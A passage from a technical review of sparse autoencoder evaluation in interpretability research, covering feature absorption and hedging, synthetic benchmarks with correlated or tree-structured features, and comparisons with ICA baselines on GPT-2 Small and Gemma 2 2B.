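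Ghosh and colleagues did not find that more training data reduced absorption. For ReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, absorption was significantly worse in the reference trained on 500 million tokens than in the SAEs trained on less data. For BatchTopK, there was no significant difference. We would expect this if absorption is part of the solution that the loss favours, rather than a result of too little training.

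### Artificial data with dependent features

Many recovery tests draw the features independently, which makes them too easy in this respect. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates artificial activations from features that can be correlated or form trees, in which a child is active only if its parent is. Separate settings control how strong the correlations are and how complex their pattern is.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a version with 16,384 features, whose true directions are random unit vectors, and describes two scores. The first pairs the SAE's decoder directions with the true ones and averages the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. The second pairs each latent with the true feature whose activity it follows most closely, then computes an F1 score. This combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent is active) with recall (the share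 of the feature's occurrences during which the latent is active).

The parent and child example shows why both cosines and F1 scores are useful. In the absorbed dictionary, the parent latent has a cosine of 1 and an F1 score of 0.8, while the child latent has a cosine of 0.71 and an F1 score of 1. The child's error is in its direction and the parent's is in its activity, so a test based only on directions would give the parent latent a perfect score.

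Correlated features cause a different problem, which the *SynthSAEBench* paper calls feature hedging, when the dictionary has too few latents to represent them all. Suppose an SAE has a single latent for the same parent and child. Without a sparsity penalty or offsets, the direction with the smallest squared error is tilted 22.5° from the parent towards the child. Its average error is 0.059, compared with 0.1 for the parent's own direction. If each feature occurred as often as before but independently of the other, the tilt would be 8°, and if they never occurred together it would be zero. A direction tilted by 22.5° still has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the parent, so a latent can score well against a true feature and still contain a good deal of another.

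Both errors can be the same in every run, so some of the features that reappear most reliably in real SAEs may be combinations of concepts that usually occur together.

### ICA on the same activations

When the dictionary is unknown, researchers can also examine an SAE by comparing it with another method on the same activations. Cunningham and colleagues compared an SAE with ICA in 2023 and found that the SAE's advantage was gone by layer 4. According to Liu and Han, that comparison used a standard ICA implementation from scikit-learn, and such implementations often fail to converge on language-model activations.

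Liu and Han ran ordinary FastICA, a widely used ICA algorithm, on one million activations per layer from GPT-2 Small, and it converged in only 2 of 12 layers. Scaling every activation to length 1 before whitening, which reduces the influence of a few tokens with extremely large activations, raised this to 8. Accepting a solution once 95% of the components had settled added another two layers.

With these changes, ICA did well in tests of usefulness. Liu and Han found that it rivals public SAEs in text classification when results are averaged over eight datasets and two layers in each of three models. ICA consistently beat PCA in the same test. On Gemma 2 2B it also beat smaller dictionaries taken from an SAE with several nested dictionaries, so reducing the size of an SAE's dictionary does not by itself reproduce what ICA finds.

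Liu and Han also removed the components most associated with one category and checked whether performance dropped more for that category's classifier than for the others. ICA did better than the SAEs when few or moderately many components were removed, and the SAEs matched or overtook it as the number grew. ICA has far fewer components, so removing the same number takes away a much larger share of its basis. Liu and Han caution that this test is sensitive to its settings and advise against relying on it alone.

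ICA components also behave differently from SAE features. In Liu and Han's example sentence about a trip to the bank, several ICA components stay active across related words such as "deposit", "check" and "cash", while SAE features mostly peak at one word or a short phrase. Projections onto SAE decoder directions are more non-Gaussian than projections onto random directions, but less so than ICA components, which ICA chooses to maximise non-Gaussianity. Part of this gap may come from the measurement. Projecting onto a decoder direction picks up interference from every other direction that overlaps with it, and the SAE's encoder can remove some of that interference.

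A complete ICA baseline can show that a task does not need an overcomplete dictionary, for example when a few of its 768 components predict a category as well as a few latents from a much larger SAE. The baseline can also provide evidence for individual features, because a direction that both methods find is unlikely to be an artefact of the SAE's encoder. However, both methods favour sparse outputs, so they could share a bias.

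ICA cannot be used to determine whether an overcomplete SAE is correct. It returns at most n components, so most features in a larger dictionary have no component to match, and a low cosine similarity between a feature and the ICA components is not evidence against the SAE. If the data come from an overcomplete dictionary, the ICA components may not correspond to any of its elements. An example is the dictionary with three elements at 0°, 60° and 120° and independent, equally distributed coefficients. The data are already white apart from an overall scale, and their kurtosis is the same in every direction, so all rotations are equally good solutions for an ICA algorithm that maximises kurtosis. The algorithm returns two perpendicular directions, and at most one of them can be a true element because no two true elements are perpendicular.
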